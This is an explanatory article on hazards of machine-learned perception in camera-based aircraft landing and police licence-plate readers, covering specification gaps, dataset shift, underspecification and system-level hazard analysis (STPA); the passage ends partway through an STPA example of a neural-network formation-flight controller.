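# Hazards of machine-learned perception in autonomous flight and licence-plate reading

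## What hand-written controllers, learned flight components and plate readers do

Machine-learned perception uses software trained on examples to turn sensor data, usually camera images, into facts that a machine or a person can act on. Experimental landing systems use it to find a runway in an image from an onboard camera. Police plate readers (also called ALPR or ANPR, for automatic licence-plate or number-plate recognition) use it to turn a photograph of a passing car into a short line of text. The trained software in both is called a *learned component*, or a "learning-enabled component" in some of the safety literature. Its behaviour comes from training data, not from rules that someone wrote, so engineers cannot check it line by line against requirements as they do with ordinary flight software. How much this matters for safety is disputed.

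### A hand-written pitch controller

A *hand-written controller* is control software whose rules and formulas engineers wrote to meet stated requirements. Take one that holds an aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizon. Many times a second it subtracts the measured pitch from the wanted pitch, multiplies the difference by a fixed number (the gain), and sends the result to the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. A last step keeps the command within ±15 degrees:

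$$\text{command} = \text{limit}\big(\text{gain} \times (\text{wanted pitch} - \text{measured pitch}),\ -15^\circ,\ +15^\circ\big)$$

With a gain of 2, a nose 3 degrees too low produces a command of 6 degrees. A nose 10 degrees too low would produce a command of 20 degrees, which the limit cuts to 15.

An engineer can explain where each of these numbers came from. The gain comes from a calculation of how the aircraft responds, and the 15 degrees may come from the load that the tail can bear. Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, depends on such explanations. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the results of those tests. The tracing also shows that all the code in the program has a purpose.

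Code that meets all its requirements does not show that the aircraft is safe, because the control loop works only from the *measured* pitch. If the sensor reads 10 degrees too low on a level aircraft, the loop will command 15 degrees of nose-up elevator and still meet its requirements.

### From camera image to elevator

Airliners that land automatically mostly follow radio beams from ground transmitters, the Instrument Landing System (ILS). *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) presents camera-based landing as a backup for when GPS or the ILS is degraded, jammed or unavailable. For small aircraft, landing accidents are another reason to develop it. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a joint project of the Swiss company Daedalean and the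 US Federal Aviation Administration, cites a statistic that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing.

The chain begins with a single camera image. A neural network passes the pixels through layers of simple arithmetic, governed by millions of adjustable numbers, and marks anything that resembles a runway. In the pipeline that Theau and Ducoffe tested, the network gives each candidate a surrounding box, the pixel positions of the four runway corners and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A short hand-written rule then keeps the candidate with the highest score, if that score reaches a threshold.

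Once the network has located the runway's corners in the image, a database supplies their true positions on the ground. A standard algorithm, the Perspective-n-Point solver, uses both sets of positions to calculate where the camera was and which way it pointed. Late in the approach, the near corners slide out of the frame, but part of an edge usually stays in view after its end has gone. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, therefore trained a detector to output the runway's lines as well as its corners.

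Guidance software compares the resulting position with the planned path. In the landing system of *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), that path starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. If the position estimate puts the aircraft at that distance but only 100 metres up, guidance calculates that it is 20 metres below the path and commands a higher pitch, and a loop like the one above moves the elevator. The Daedalean system reports vertical and horizontal deviation much as an ILS receiver would. Other designs first combine the camera's estimate with other sources. The one in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) uses a filter to combine it with satellite navigation, the ILS, inertial sensors and a radio altimeter.

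Usually only the marking of the runway is learned. In the architecture of Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous cargo aircraft at Xwing and Stanford, conventional code tracks the runway's corners from frame to frame, calculates the position and runs a "health monitor". The monitor checks whether the confidence is high enough, whether the corners make geometric sense and whether the position has suddenly jumped. Daedalean's system uses one network to find the runway and another to extract its geometry from a cropped image, followed by classical software. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar division in a taxiing aircraft, where a network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline and a textbook controller steers.

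A small part of the software can still contribute a large share of the error. Theau and Ducoffe ran the geometric solver on 1,000 runway images twice, once with the true corner positions and once with the network's. The median error in the aircraft's position was about 70 metres (2.2%) with the true corners and about 201 metres (5.9%) with the network's. These are single-image estimates, before any filtering or cross-checking, but all later processing starts from them.

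### Networks that issue the commands themselves

Some learned components also control the aircraft. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing drone built at Delft University of Technology. One trained policy takes in an outline image of the gates (made by a separate network), the drone's rotation rates and its propeller speeds, and outputs a power setting between 0 and 1 for each of the four motors. There is no hand-written pitch loop between the policy and the motors. The drone reached 21 metres per second and accelerations of 6 g. The quadrotor policy in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) is given a photograph and flies to the spot where it was taken, without explicitly calculating its own position.

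Larger aircraft have also had neural networks in the control loop. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project, which between 2006 and 2008 flew a control law combined with a network that kept adjusting itself during flight. The project revealed problems including unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions, and in 2009 NASA started a successor project with validation as a primary aim. Runway detectors are more predictable in this respect because their developers normally freeze them after training.

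Intermediate outputs matter for safety because engineers can inspect them. A landing pipeline produces a position estimate, which other software can compare with GPS or the radio altimeter before any control surface moves. A network that turns pixels directly into motor commands need not produce such an estimate, although Verraest and colleagues designed theirs so that position and speed can be decoded from its internal state. Machine learning is still used more often for perception than for direct control. In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues call perception the key application of machine learning in drones.

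### From number plate to police stop

A plate reader has a similar chain, with a person at the end. *A New Hybrid Model of Generative Adversarial Network* (2025) divides the reading into four steps: cleaning up the image, finding the plate, separating the characters and recognising each one. In the United States, the reader must also infer the issuing state from the plate's design or serial number format, because two states can issue the same characters to different cars.

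The system then runs an ordinary database search, comparing the text with a *hot list* of wanted plates. A match sends an alert to an officer, who decides whether to stop the car. Even when the search works correctly, it can produce a *false alert*, an alert on a vehicle that is not wanted. This can happen if the reader mistakes an 8 for a B and the resulting text matches somebody else's plate on the list, or if a correctly read plate matches an entry that should have been removed weeks ago.

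Programmers of earlier readers wrote routines by hand to pick out edges and strokes, and the software matched the resulting shapes against stored descriptions of letters and digits. *Character Recognition of Nepali Number Plate* (2026) describes an early Nepali reader that combined hand design with learning. It used a hand-designed method to summarise each character by the directions of its edges, then sorted the summaries with a classifier trained on examples. This reader reached 75% accuracy and struggled when the structure of plates varied. A later system built on neural networks reached 93%, though the two figures may not come from comparable plates. Airbus's innovation centre Acubed gives the same reason for using neural networks on runways. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes hand-crafted methods as "too brittle in unconstrained environments".

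### Training, test accuracy and confidence

To train a runway detector, people first mark the runway in thousands of images. The training program runs a few images through the network, compares the output with the marks, and calculates a number, the *loss*, that measures the error. It then changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats. Durand and colleagues did this four images at a time for up to 90,000 rounds. They kept the version from about round 50,000 because it had the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images. Training for longer can make a network less accurate on new images even as it fits the training images better.

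The loss seldom reaches zero. Even a loss of zero would guarantee nothing about images that arrive after deployment, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), so the outputs stay approximate. Reading the program also reveals little about how the network will behave. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) note that a network's code is a simple run of arithmetic, while its behaviour depends on the trained numbers. They cite a case in which one randomly picked test input exercised 100% of the code. For the pitch controller, 100% coverage would at least mean that the test had reached every rule.

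*Test accuracy* is how well the finished component does on labelled examples that its developers kept out of training. Its meaning depends on how they chose those examples. Durand and colleagues at Xwing tested on 3,488 images, none from a landing sequence used in training. They deliberately trained on every runway where the aircraft was expected to operate, so their test measures how well the detector does on a new flight to a familiar runway. That may be all that a cargo airline needs, but it gives little evidence of how the detector would do on a diversion to an airport missing from the training data, which is why Durand and colleagues wanted alternate airports in the training set as well. Fritsch and colleagues separated whole airports, training on 95 and testing on ten others.

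A *confidence score* is a number that the network assigns to each output. It can be treated as a probability only if somebody has checked that it matches how often detections are right, for example that about nine in ten detections scored 0.9 are correct. Developers choose a cut-off and discard detections that score below it. Durand and colleagues set theirs at 0.7, and Theau and Ducoffe at 0.25. Raising the cut-off removes more false detections but also discards more real runways.

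Checking the scores against data works only for conditions that resemble the data. The landing system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* used over a million real images, with 5% reserved for correcting the network's estimates of its own error. On a foggy approach to Charlotte, where conditions were unlike the training images, the corrected estimates still failed to capture the extra uncertainty. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called *dataset shift*.

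### Hazards and how engineers look for them

The National Academies typically use *harm* to mean injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. An aircraft too low on approach is in a hazardous state even if the ground ahead is flat and it lands without trouble. A *failure mode* is a particular way a component can stop meeting its requirement.

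The severity of the failure mode "runway not detected" depends on the rest of the aircraft. In an illustrative analysis, Durand and colleagues class it as "major" and allow it once in 10,000 approaches, but they class an erroneous pitch angle as "catastrophic" and allow it once in a billion. An aircraft that fails to detect the runway still has its other sources of guidance, whereas a wrong pitch angle feeds directly into the control loop that moves the elevator.

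With plate readers, the hazard is an officer acting on a false alert, and the harm depends on how the stop goes. Holding a driver at the roadside for an hour and releasing them unhurt does not fit the usual definition of harm well. Anyone who applies aviation's methods to policing has to decide early whether such a stop counts as harm.

*Hazard analysis* is a structured search for hazards, their causes and the constraints that would prevent them. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to each flow or quantity in a design so that a team thinks of deviations it might otherwise miss. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands in a system's control loops, including commands given when nothing has failed.

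### Four views

Researchers disagree about whether these methods can handle a learned component. Some argue that learned perception has no usable specification, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a runway, and so nobody can list in advance all the ways of getting it wrong. Defenders of system-level analysis, particularly STPA, reply that their method already covers learned components, because it starts from what the aircraft must not do and does not require analysing the inside of the detector. Others want hazard categories specific to learned components, which would sort outputs, including correct ones, by how they can endanger the wider system. Still others would focus on safeguards outside the component, using monitors that can block or replace its output and bounds on its error that are tight enough to prove the whole system safe.

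Much of the disagreement is about whether an analyst must know how a detector goes wrong or only what a wrong position would do to the aircraft. The case for monitors also depends on whether a check can recognise a bad output without solving the perception problem again. Hand-written controllers can have these hazards too, though arguments about learned components often assume otherwise. The pitch loop with the faulty sensor followed its written rule exactly and still pushed the nose the wrong way.

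## The view that learned perception has no usable specification

The pessimistic view of learned perception starts from the fact that engineers use it for tasks they cannot specify. If someone could write down which patterns of pixels make a runway, a programmer could turn the description into code, and nobody would need thousands of labelled images. Yet safety standards assume that there is a complete specification to check the software against.

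Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined this problem for ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. The standard requires rigour in development rather than focusing on how often software fails: engineers refine safety goals into increasingly detailed requirements, check each level against the one above, and test the finished code against them. Learned components are hard to develop this way because nobody can completely write the requirement for a task like recognising a pedestrian, since people's own grasp of such categories rests partly on examples. Engineers also cannot check a neural network's internal logic by reading it.

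Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods would still apply, giving extra weight to the highly recommended ones. For readable software with no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. For unreadable software with a specification, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods, which include code inspections and walkthroughs. A runway detector usually lacks both a full specification and readable logic, a combination they did not score. Their figures measure how poorly the standard fits learned software. They don't measure how much more dangerous that software is, because they count methods rather than the faults each method would catch.

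Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, even though every labelled image is an example of correct behaviour. A specification covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, of which a training set contains only some, and these may not represent the rest. The National Academies accept that the data in effect specify a learned component, but add that this specification will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an image between two training images should get an answer between their two answers. Some learning methods have trouble meeting this condition.

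### Tracing a requirement to its tests

The last step of the pitch controller keeps the elevator command within ±15 degrees. An engineer can trace that requirement through the code to the test cases, with *x* as the command before limiting:

| Requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A command above 15° becomes 15° | if x > 15, output 15 | 15.1 gives 15; 20 gives 15 |
| A command below −15° becomes −15° | if x < −15, output −15 | −15.1 gives −15; −20 gives −15 |
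| Any other command passes unchanged | otherwise, output x | −15, 0 and 15 come out unchanged |

Seven tests cover much of the code's behaviour because the code treats every command above 15 degrees the same way, so a test at 20 also shows what happens at 200. The trace would reveal a fourth line of code that had no matching requirement, but not a requirement that everyone forgot. For example, if a failed sensor makes *x* "not a number", a special value that computers use for invalid results, both comparisons are false and the invalid value passes through to the elevator. Hand-written flight software has had missing requirements of this general kind.

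An engineer can improve the requirement "detect the runway" by defining the output: the detector shall give the pixel positions of the runway's four corners, each within three pixels of the true position. This requirement is good as far as it goes. Surveyors have measured where the corners are, so a tester who knows where the camera was can calculate the right answer. In this respect, a runway is much easier to specify than a pedestrian.

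The first difficulty is stating the conditions under which the detector must meet the requirement. "Whenever the runway is in front of the camera" is too strict, because fog may hide the runway completely. "Whenever the runway is visible" doesn't specify how much of it must be visible, or to whom. A tester can measure "in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres", but in those conditions snow may still cover the markings, low sun may reflect off wet asphalt, and a parallel taxiway may look more like a runway than the runway itself. Each exception requires another clause, with terms such as "snow cover" and "glare" that nobody has defined in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. They give the example of defining a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, which introduces four more concepts that nobody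 can define in pixels.

Engineers could not trace even a complete requirement to a particular part of the software. No identifiable group of the network's parameters makes it ignore taxiways, so an engineer has nothing to check against the clause requiring that behaviour. The clause also gives testers no threshold, such as 15 degrees, at which behaviour should change, and no reason to think that one snowy image represents the others.

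People who work closely with certification consider this a major problem. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature and held workshops with the Swedish car industry for *Safely Entering the Deep*, and concluded that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not carry over to neural networks. They also cite a report for NASA's Langley Research Center on adaptive aircraft systems, which presents complete requirements as the hardest certification challenge. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that included engineers from Airbus, Thales and Safran, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges.

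### Why running every line tests so little

A greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, is far smaller than anything a landing camera would produce. The number of different images of that size is

$$256^{64 \times 64} = 256^{4096} \approx 10^{9864}$$

No test campaign could cover more than a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ images, but that matters less than it seems to. Most of them are grey static that no camera will ever record, and the pitch limiter can also have too many inputs to test one by one. If it stores its input as an ordinary 64-bit number, that input has up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Engineers can still test the limiter because its code divides the inputs into three ranges and does one simple thing in each, but they have no comparable division for the detector.

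*Code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because the same lines of code run for every image. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's internal units that at least one test has activated. Salay and Czarnecki would accept such measures as a prompt for finding new test images. However, an individual unit has no requirement of its own, so activating it in a test does not show whether it worked correctly.

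Salay and Czarnecki also want developers to find out why each test passed. A network can give the right answer for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. The National Academies describe a bear-versus-dog classifier that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Neither code coverage nor a test set in which the bears also stood in snow would have revealed this.

### Dataset shift

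A change in the world after training can cause failures that nobody listed. Machine-learning researchers commonly distinguish covariate, prior and concept shift by what has changed in the relation between the image, *x*, and the right answer, *y*.

In *covariate shift*, the images change but the right answer for any given image does not, so $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This happens when a detector trained on summer approaches is used at a snow-covered airport, or when a plate reader trained on pictures from overpasses is installed in a patrol car, where the camera is lower and the angles are sharper. The workshops that Borg and colleagues ran with car-makers raised a similar question, whether data recorded from a car's height could be used for a truck.

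*Prior shift* changes how common each answer is, $p(y)$, while the images for each answer look the same as before. Suppose a detector finds 99% of runways and wrongly marks a runway in 1% of images that contain none. If half the images contain a runway, 99% of its detections are right. If the crew switches it on much earlier in the flight, when only one image in a hundred contains a runway, half of the same detector's detections are wrong. Similarly, a plate reader trained in a state that seldom issues the letter O will tend to read a doubtful round shape as a zero, which causes errors in a state that issues the letter often.

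Under *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same image changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, an airport may turn a runway into a taxiway that looks the same on camera until someone repaints it. Or a state may adopt a plate design that only its neighbour used before, so that a reader that infers the issuing state from the design starts assigning cars to the wrong state. More training images from before the change would not help in either case.

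The National Academies divide the subject by cause instead: training data that miss part of the operating domain, training data that come from a simulator, and rare situations that become common. Before deployment, a team could use either list to ask what might change, and would think of snow, for example. The pessimists argue that the team could never tell from either list whether it had thought of everything.

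Hand-written controllers can also fail when conditions change. The gain in a pitch loop, for example, is right only for a certain range of airspeeds. But the engineer who calculated the gain can state that range, because the calculation included airspeed. The developers of a learned detector can state which images they collected, but they usually cannot say how different new images can be before the detector stops working.

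### Underspecification

Even if the world stays the same, a training process may not determine how the component will behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on examples held out from the training data. The developers end up with one of these models by chance, for instance through the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training images.

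In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted how it would rank on the pixelated one.

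Any two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images, despite their equal scores. The figure was 51% on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

Test results therefore apply to one particular set of trained weights. If the developers retrain the network after adding new airports, the new version can match the old one's score and still respond differently to haze. Approval based on the old version's haze tests would then provide little assurance about the new one.

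The experiment is limited evidence about landing systems. Pixelation lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 56 points, far more than the 2.4-point spread between copies, so anyone who ran the pixelation test once would have rejected all fifty. The classifiers also had to choose among a thousand kinds of object, which leaves much more room for disagreement than finding one runway. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a larger model on far more data. These did better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5%, and varied less than the ResNet-50 copies, but they varied more on images with altered contrast.

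Their medical example is closer to the case of a police force buying new cameras. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values. Accuracy varied more between versions on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Testing on the new camera would expose the problem, if somebody recognises that the change of camera needs testing.

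### Rare inputs

Training reduces the average error, so a network can do well by handling common cases and failing on rare ones. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a runway closed for repairs. A detector that gets every such image wrong loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. That is about a tenth of the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found between random seeds on the ordinary test, so the overall score would not reveal the problem. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations are often rare, so a training set often has few examples of the situations that matter most for safety.

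Developers of self-driving cars have spent years finding rare cases and adding them to their systems, but *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) questions where this leads. Its example is the separate software that developers are building to recognise sirens, work out where they come from and distinguish real ones from fakes. Each addition deals with one known gap but makes the vehicle more complex, and there are always more unusual situations.

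Runways are easier to specify than city streets because they are limited in number, databases list them, and airports control who and what goes onto them. A cargo airline that flies to forty airports can photograph all forty in every season, though the photographs won't show building work done the following year.

### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe the problem more generally. Their *semantic gap*, another name for the *specification gap*, is the difference between what people intend a system to do, much of it unstated, and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. They trace it to three causes: a complex and changing environment, a complex system whose behaviour is hard to predict, and the transfer to that system of decisions that people used to make. A human driver knows without instruction not to follow a lane marking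 into a hole. When a system replaces the driver, someone has to specify this, along with everything else that drivers do without thinking.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty of specifying behaviour. Developers no longer have to write the behaviour down, but they do have to demonstrate that what the network has learned matches what people intended. In their example, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives "pedestrian" 26% and "road sign" 67%. Without a specification, it is hard to say what pattern of such outputs would be acceptable.

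They concede that matching a specification to people's intentions is already a general problem in complex systems, so the gap does not cleanly separate learned components from hand-written ones. The causes they give also apply unevenly to aircraft and plate readers. They have in mind systems that keep changing in use, but developers normally stop training a runway detector before it is deployed. With a plate reader, an officer still decides, at least formally, whether to stop a car.

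Developers of automated road vehicles address the lack of a specification by narrowing the task. They limit the car to certain stretches of highway in certain weather, or to mapped districts, and use learning only for well-defined functions whose errors other equipment can catch. A landing system can likewise operate only at listed airports in daylight. This makes it less useful, because the pilot of a small aircraft may need it most at an unlisted airport in bad weather. The system also needs some way to detect when the aircraft has left the permitted conditions. The National Academies note that if a camera and a trained model check for fog, that check will also make errors.

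### What a partial specification can do

Salay and Czarnecki set out the pessimistic view but also supply part of the strongest reply to it. They do not conclude that learned components are beyond assurance. They propose that developers first ask whether a hand-written component could do the job, and use one if so. "Detect pedestrians within 10 metres" needs learning, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" may not, because radar, laser ranging and conventional signal processing can find solid objects without classifying them. The simpler requirement can be enough, since a car that brakes for every obstacle will also brake for pedestrians. Where learning is unavoidable, they propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the data.

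A partial specification is a constraint that every input and output must satisfy, even though it does not determine the right output. One useful form describes how the output should respond to a change in the input. If *F* is the detector, *g* a change to the image *I*, and *g′* the matching change to the output, then

$$F(g(I)) = g'(F(I))$$

If the whole image moves ten pixels to the right, for instance, the reported corners should too. An engineer can test this on any image without a human label, and it applies to images nobody has collected yet. Other constraints come from geometry. The four corners must be a possible view of a flat rectangle with that runway's dimensions, and the resulting camera position must be above the ground. The health monitor that Durand and colleagues built into their landing system checks some such constraints in flight.

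These constraints avoid the grounding problem because they concern positions and dimensions, which software can calculate, rather than concepts like "runway marking". For the same reason, they can't establish whether the detected object is a runway. A detector that marks a straight piece of motorway as a runway, and marks it again ten pixels to the right in the shifted image, satisfies the equation. A geometric check would catch the mistake only if the motorway had the wrong proportions for a runway.

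### Requirements based on what people can see

A more ambitious kind of partial specification uses human eyesight as the reference. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the software's either. Measuring human perception would then answer the question "visible to whom?"

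Hu and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 people on an online work platform. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose between "car" and "not car". Some images were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, including artificial frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, at strengths from slight to extreme. They measured each alteration on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (almost nothing left of the original) and looked for the point at which people began to do significantly worse. For frost this was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a network must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. A second requirement, which needs no correct labels, limits how often an alteration may change the network's answer.

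A program can check both requirements automatically, unlike the requirement to "detect the runway". Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence.

With artificial noise, ResNet-50 scored 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% on the altered ones. It failed because passing required 95% confidence that accuracy had not dropped at all. Given the sampling error in the test, it would have needed to score above 100% on the altered images. Its failure therefore reflects a very strict test more than poor perception. Some of the other gaps were too large to explain this way. One network lost 8 points on small, low-resolution images with altered contrast.

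As a requirement for a landing system, the idea covers ordinary degradation of a single image, such as from haze, glare or a dirty lens, which is a large part of what worries pilots about cameras. But the requirement would need substantial additions.

- **Accuracy on clear images.** The first requirement compares a network only with its own performance on the originals. In an example that Hu and colleagues give, a network that gets one image in three right both before and after the change satisfies it. Developers would have to set a minimum accuracy separately.
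- **Position.** People answered a yes-or-no question. A pilot who can tell that there is a runway in the haze has not thereby located its corners to within three pixels, and the landing system needs the corners.
- **Time.** Hu and colleagues chose their alterations with the help of CV-HAZOP, a published checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision. They set aside the entries that involve time, because altering a single image cannot represent them. The pedestrian who becomes a road sign in the next frame is a problem of that kind.
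- **Conditions in which people cannot see.** In thick fog the human reference disappears, and the requirement with it. A backup for radio guidance might be wanted on just such a day.

The thresholds also do not transfer from one set of images to another. Hu and colleagues found different values for two collections of car photographs, so runways would need new experiments, probably with pilots. Plate reading looks like a better fit, because a plate has one correct text and an officer can usually read it from the same picture.

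More recent research has moved towards partial specifications. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and concluded that full specification is impractical and partial specification is viable, but that it is difficult to define when a partial specification is sufficient. They expect monitoring during operation to cover part of what the requirements leave out. They also found that SACE, a method from the University of York for assuring whole autonomous systems, and its companion method for learned components gave little detailed guidance on writing such requirements. This criticism predates version 1.1 of the SACE guidance, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) issued in July.

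Their survey also raises a doubt about the labels a network learns from. In an experiment they cite, people sorted a set of web pages into categories twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels matched. The corners of a runway are less a matter of opinion than categories of web page, because surveyors have measured them. But someone still has to decide whether a runway half covered in snow counts as visible, and two labellers, or the same labeller on different days, may decide differently.

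What counts as sufficient depends on what the aircraft does with the output. Durand and colleagues based their limits for missed runways and wrong pitch angles on the consequences for the aircraft, without needing to describe a runway in pixels.

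## The view that system-level hazard analysis already covers learned components

Defenders of system-level hazard analysis also reason from consequences, but they consider the whole system, working back from dangerous states to the commands that could cause them. They treat a runway detector that nobody can fully specify as one possible cause of such a command, alongside an iced-up sensor or a misinformed pilot.

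### Accidents in which nothing broke

Nancy Leveson of MIT and John Thomas developed STPA, the best-known method of this kind, partly to deal with accidents in which no part has failed. Their handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples. The Mars Polar Lander had to switch off its descent engines as soon as it landed, which it detected through sensitive sensors on its legs. These sensors also produced false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded in flight. The software requirements omitted this known behaviour, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. On ferries in Washington state, anti-theft devices disabled rental cars because the cars were moving with their engines off. The sensors, engines and anti-theft devices all worked as designed, and none of them used machine learning.

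Older methods such as FMEA examine a system's parts separately and combine the results. This works well if parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if accidents come from failures. Leveson and Thomas argue that complex software breaks both assumptions. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. In this model, accidents happen when the people, software and organisations that control a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, links new causes of loss to software and autonomy in particular, and urges engineers to shift from making components reliable to enforcing safe behaviour.

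Leveson and Thomas, who invented STPA, also write that it found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison, at lower cost. The handbook, which leaves out most references, supports this strong claim by pointing to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

### The four steps of STPA

In the first step, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved refuse to accept, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. For a camera-based landing system, one hazard is "the aircraft is below the safe approach path", while "the runway detector fails" is a possible cause that the analyst leaves until the fourth step. The analyst also inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, which in this example is that the aircraft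 must not go below the safe approach path.

In the second step, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of which people and components control which others and what feedback they receive. Every controller acts on a *process model*, its current picture of the thing it controls. A pilot's process model is a set of beliefs, while that of the guidance software in a landing system is the aircraft's estimated position, which depends on where the detector placed the runway's corners.

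In the third step, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA calls such a case an *unsafe control action*, and there are four kinds:

1. The controller does not give the command.
2. The controller gives the command, including one that is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction.
3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
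4. The controller stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". This is a reasonable claim about commands, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and the commands it gives can only differ in content, timing and duration. But every unsafe control action also needs a context, and no proof shows that the list of contexts is complete. For example, an analyst who does not consider that a runway may be closed for repairs will miss the unsafe control action "guidance continues the descent when the runway is closed".

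The context has to describe the actual situation, not the controller's estimate of it. In the handbook's example, an automatic brake gives the brake command "during normal takeoff". Leveson and Thomas reject the wording "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" because it gives a cause rather than the context. This rule makes the method attractive for learned components, because an analyst can write "guidance commands a steeper descent when the aircraft is already below the path" without knowing whether snow, glare or a taxiway caused the detector's error.

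In the fourth step, the analyst asks why each unsafe control action might occur and why a safe command might have no effect. For the landing system, one answer is that the estimated height is greater than the true height. This scenario covers every way the detector could produce such an estimate, including ways nobody has thought of. It is also enough to justify requiring the aircraft to abandon the approach if the camera's estimate and the radio altimeter's reading differ by more than a set amount. But choosing that amount requires knowing how large the detector's ordinary errors are. The scenario doesn't provide this information, nor does it identify the weather in which errors grow.

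### A neural network in formation flight

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) is the first STPA of a neural-network flight controller with a backup. It covers a hypothetical US Air Force flight test called Have Leash, in which a network trained by trial and error in simulation would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The backup would alter any command that threatened a collision or took the wingman out of its permitted airspace, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

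The hazard analysis lists five losses: death or injury (A1), damage to property on the ground (A2), damage to an aircraft (A3), the consequences of entering prohibited airspace (A4) and failure to achieve the mission's goals (A5). Six hazards lead to these losses.

| Hazard | Safety constraint | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground | Keep the minimum separation | A1, A2, A3 |
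| The aircraft loses control | Maintain control | A1, A2, A3 |
| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | Stay inside the airspace | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too aggressively | Stay within the limits of the pilot and the structure | A1, A2, A3 |
| The aircraft does not keep its data for analysis | Store the data until someone has offloaded it | A5 |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Carry out the plan | A5 |

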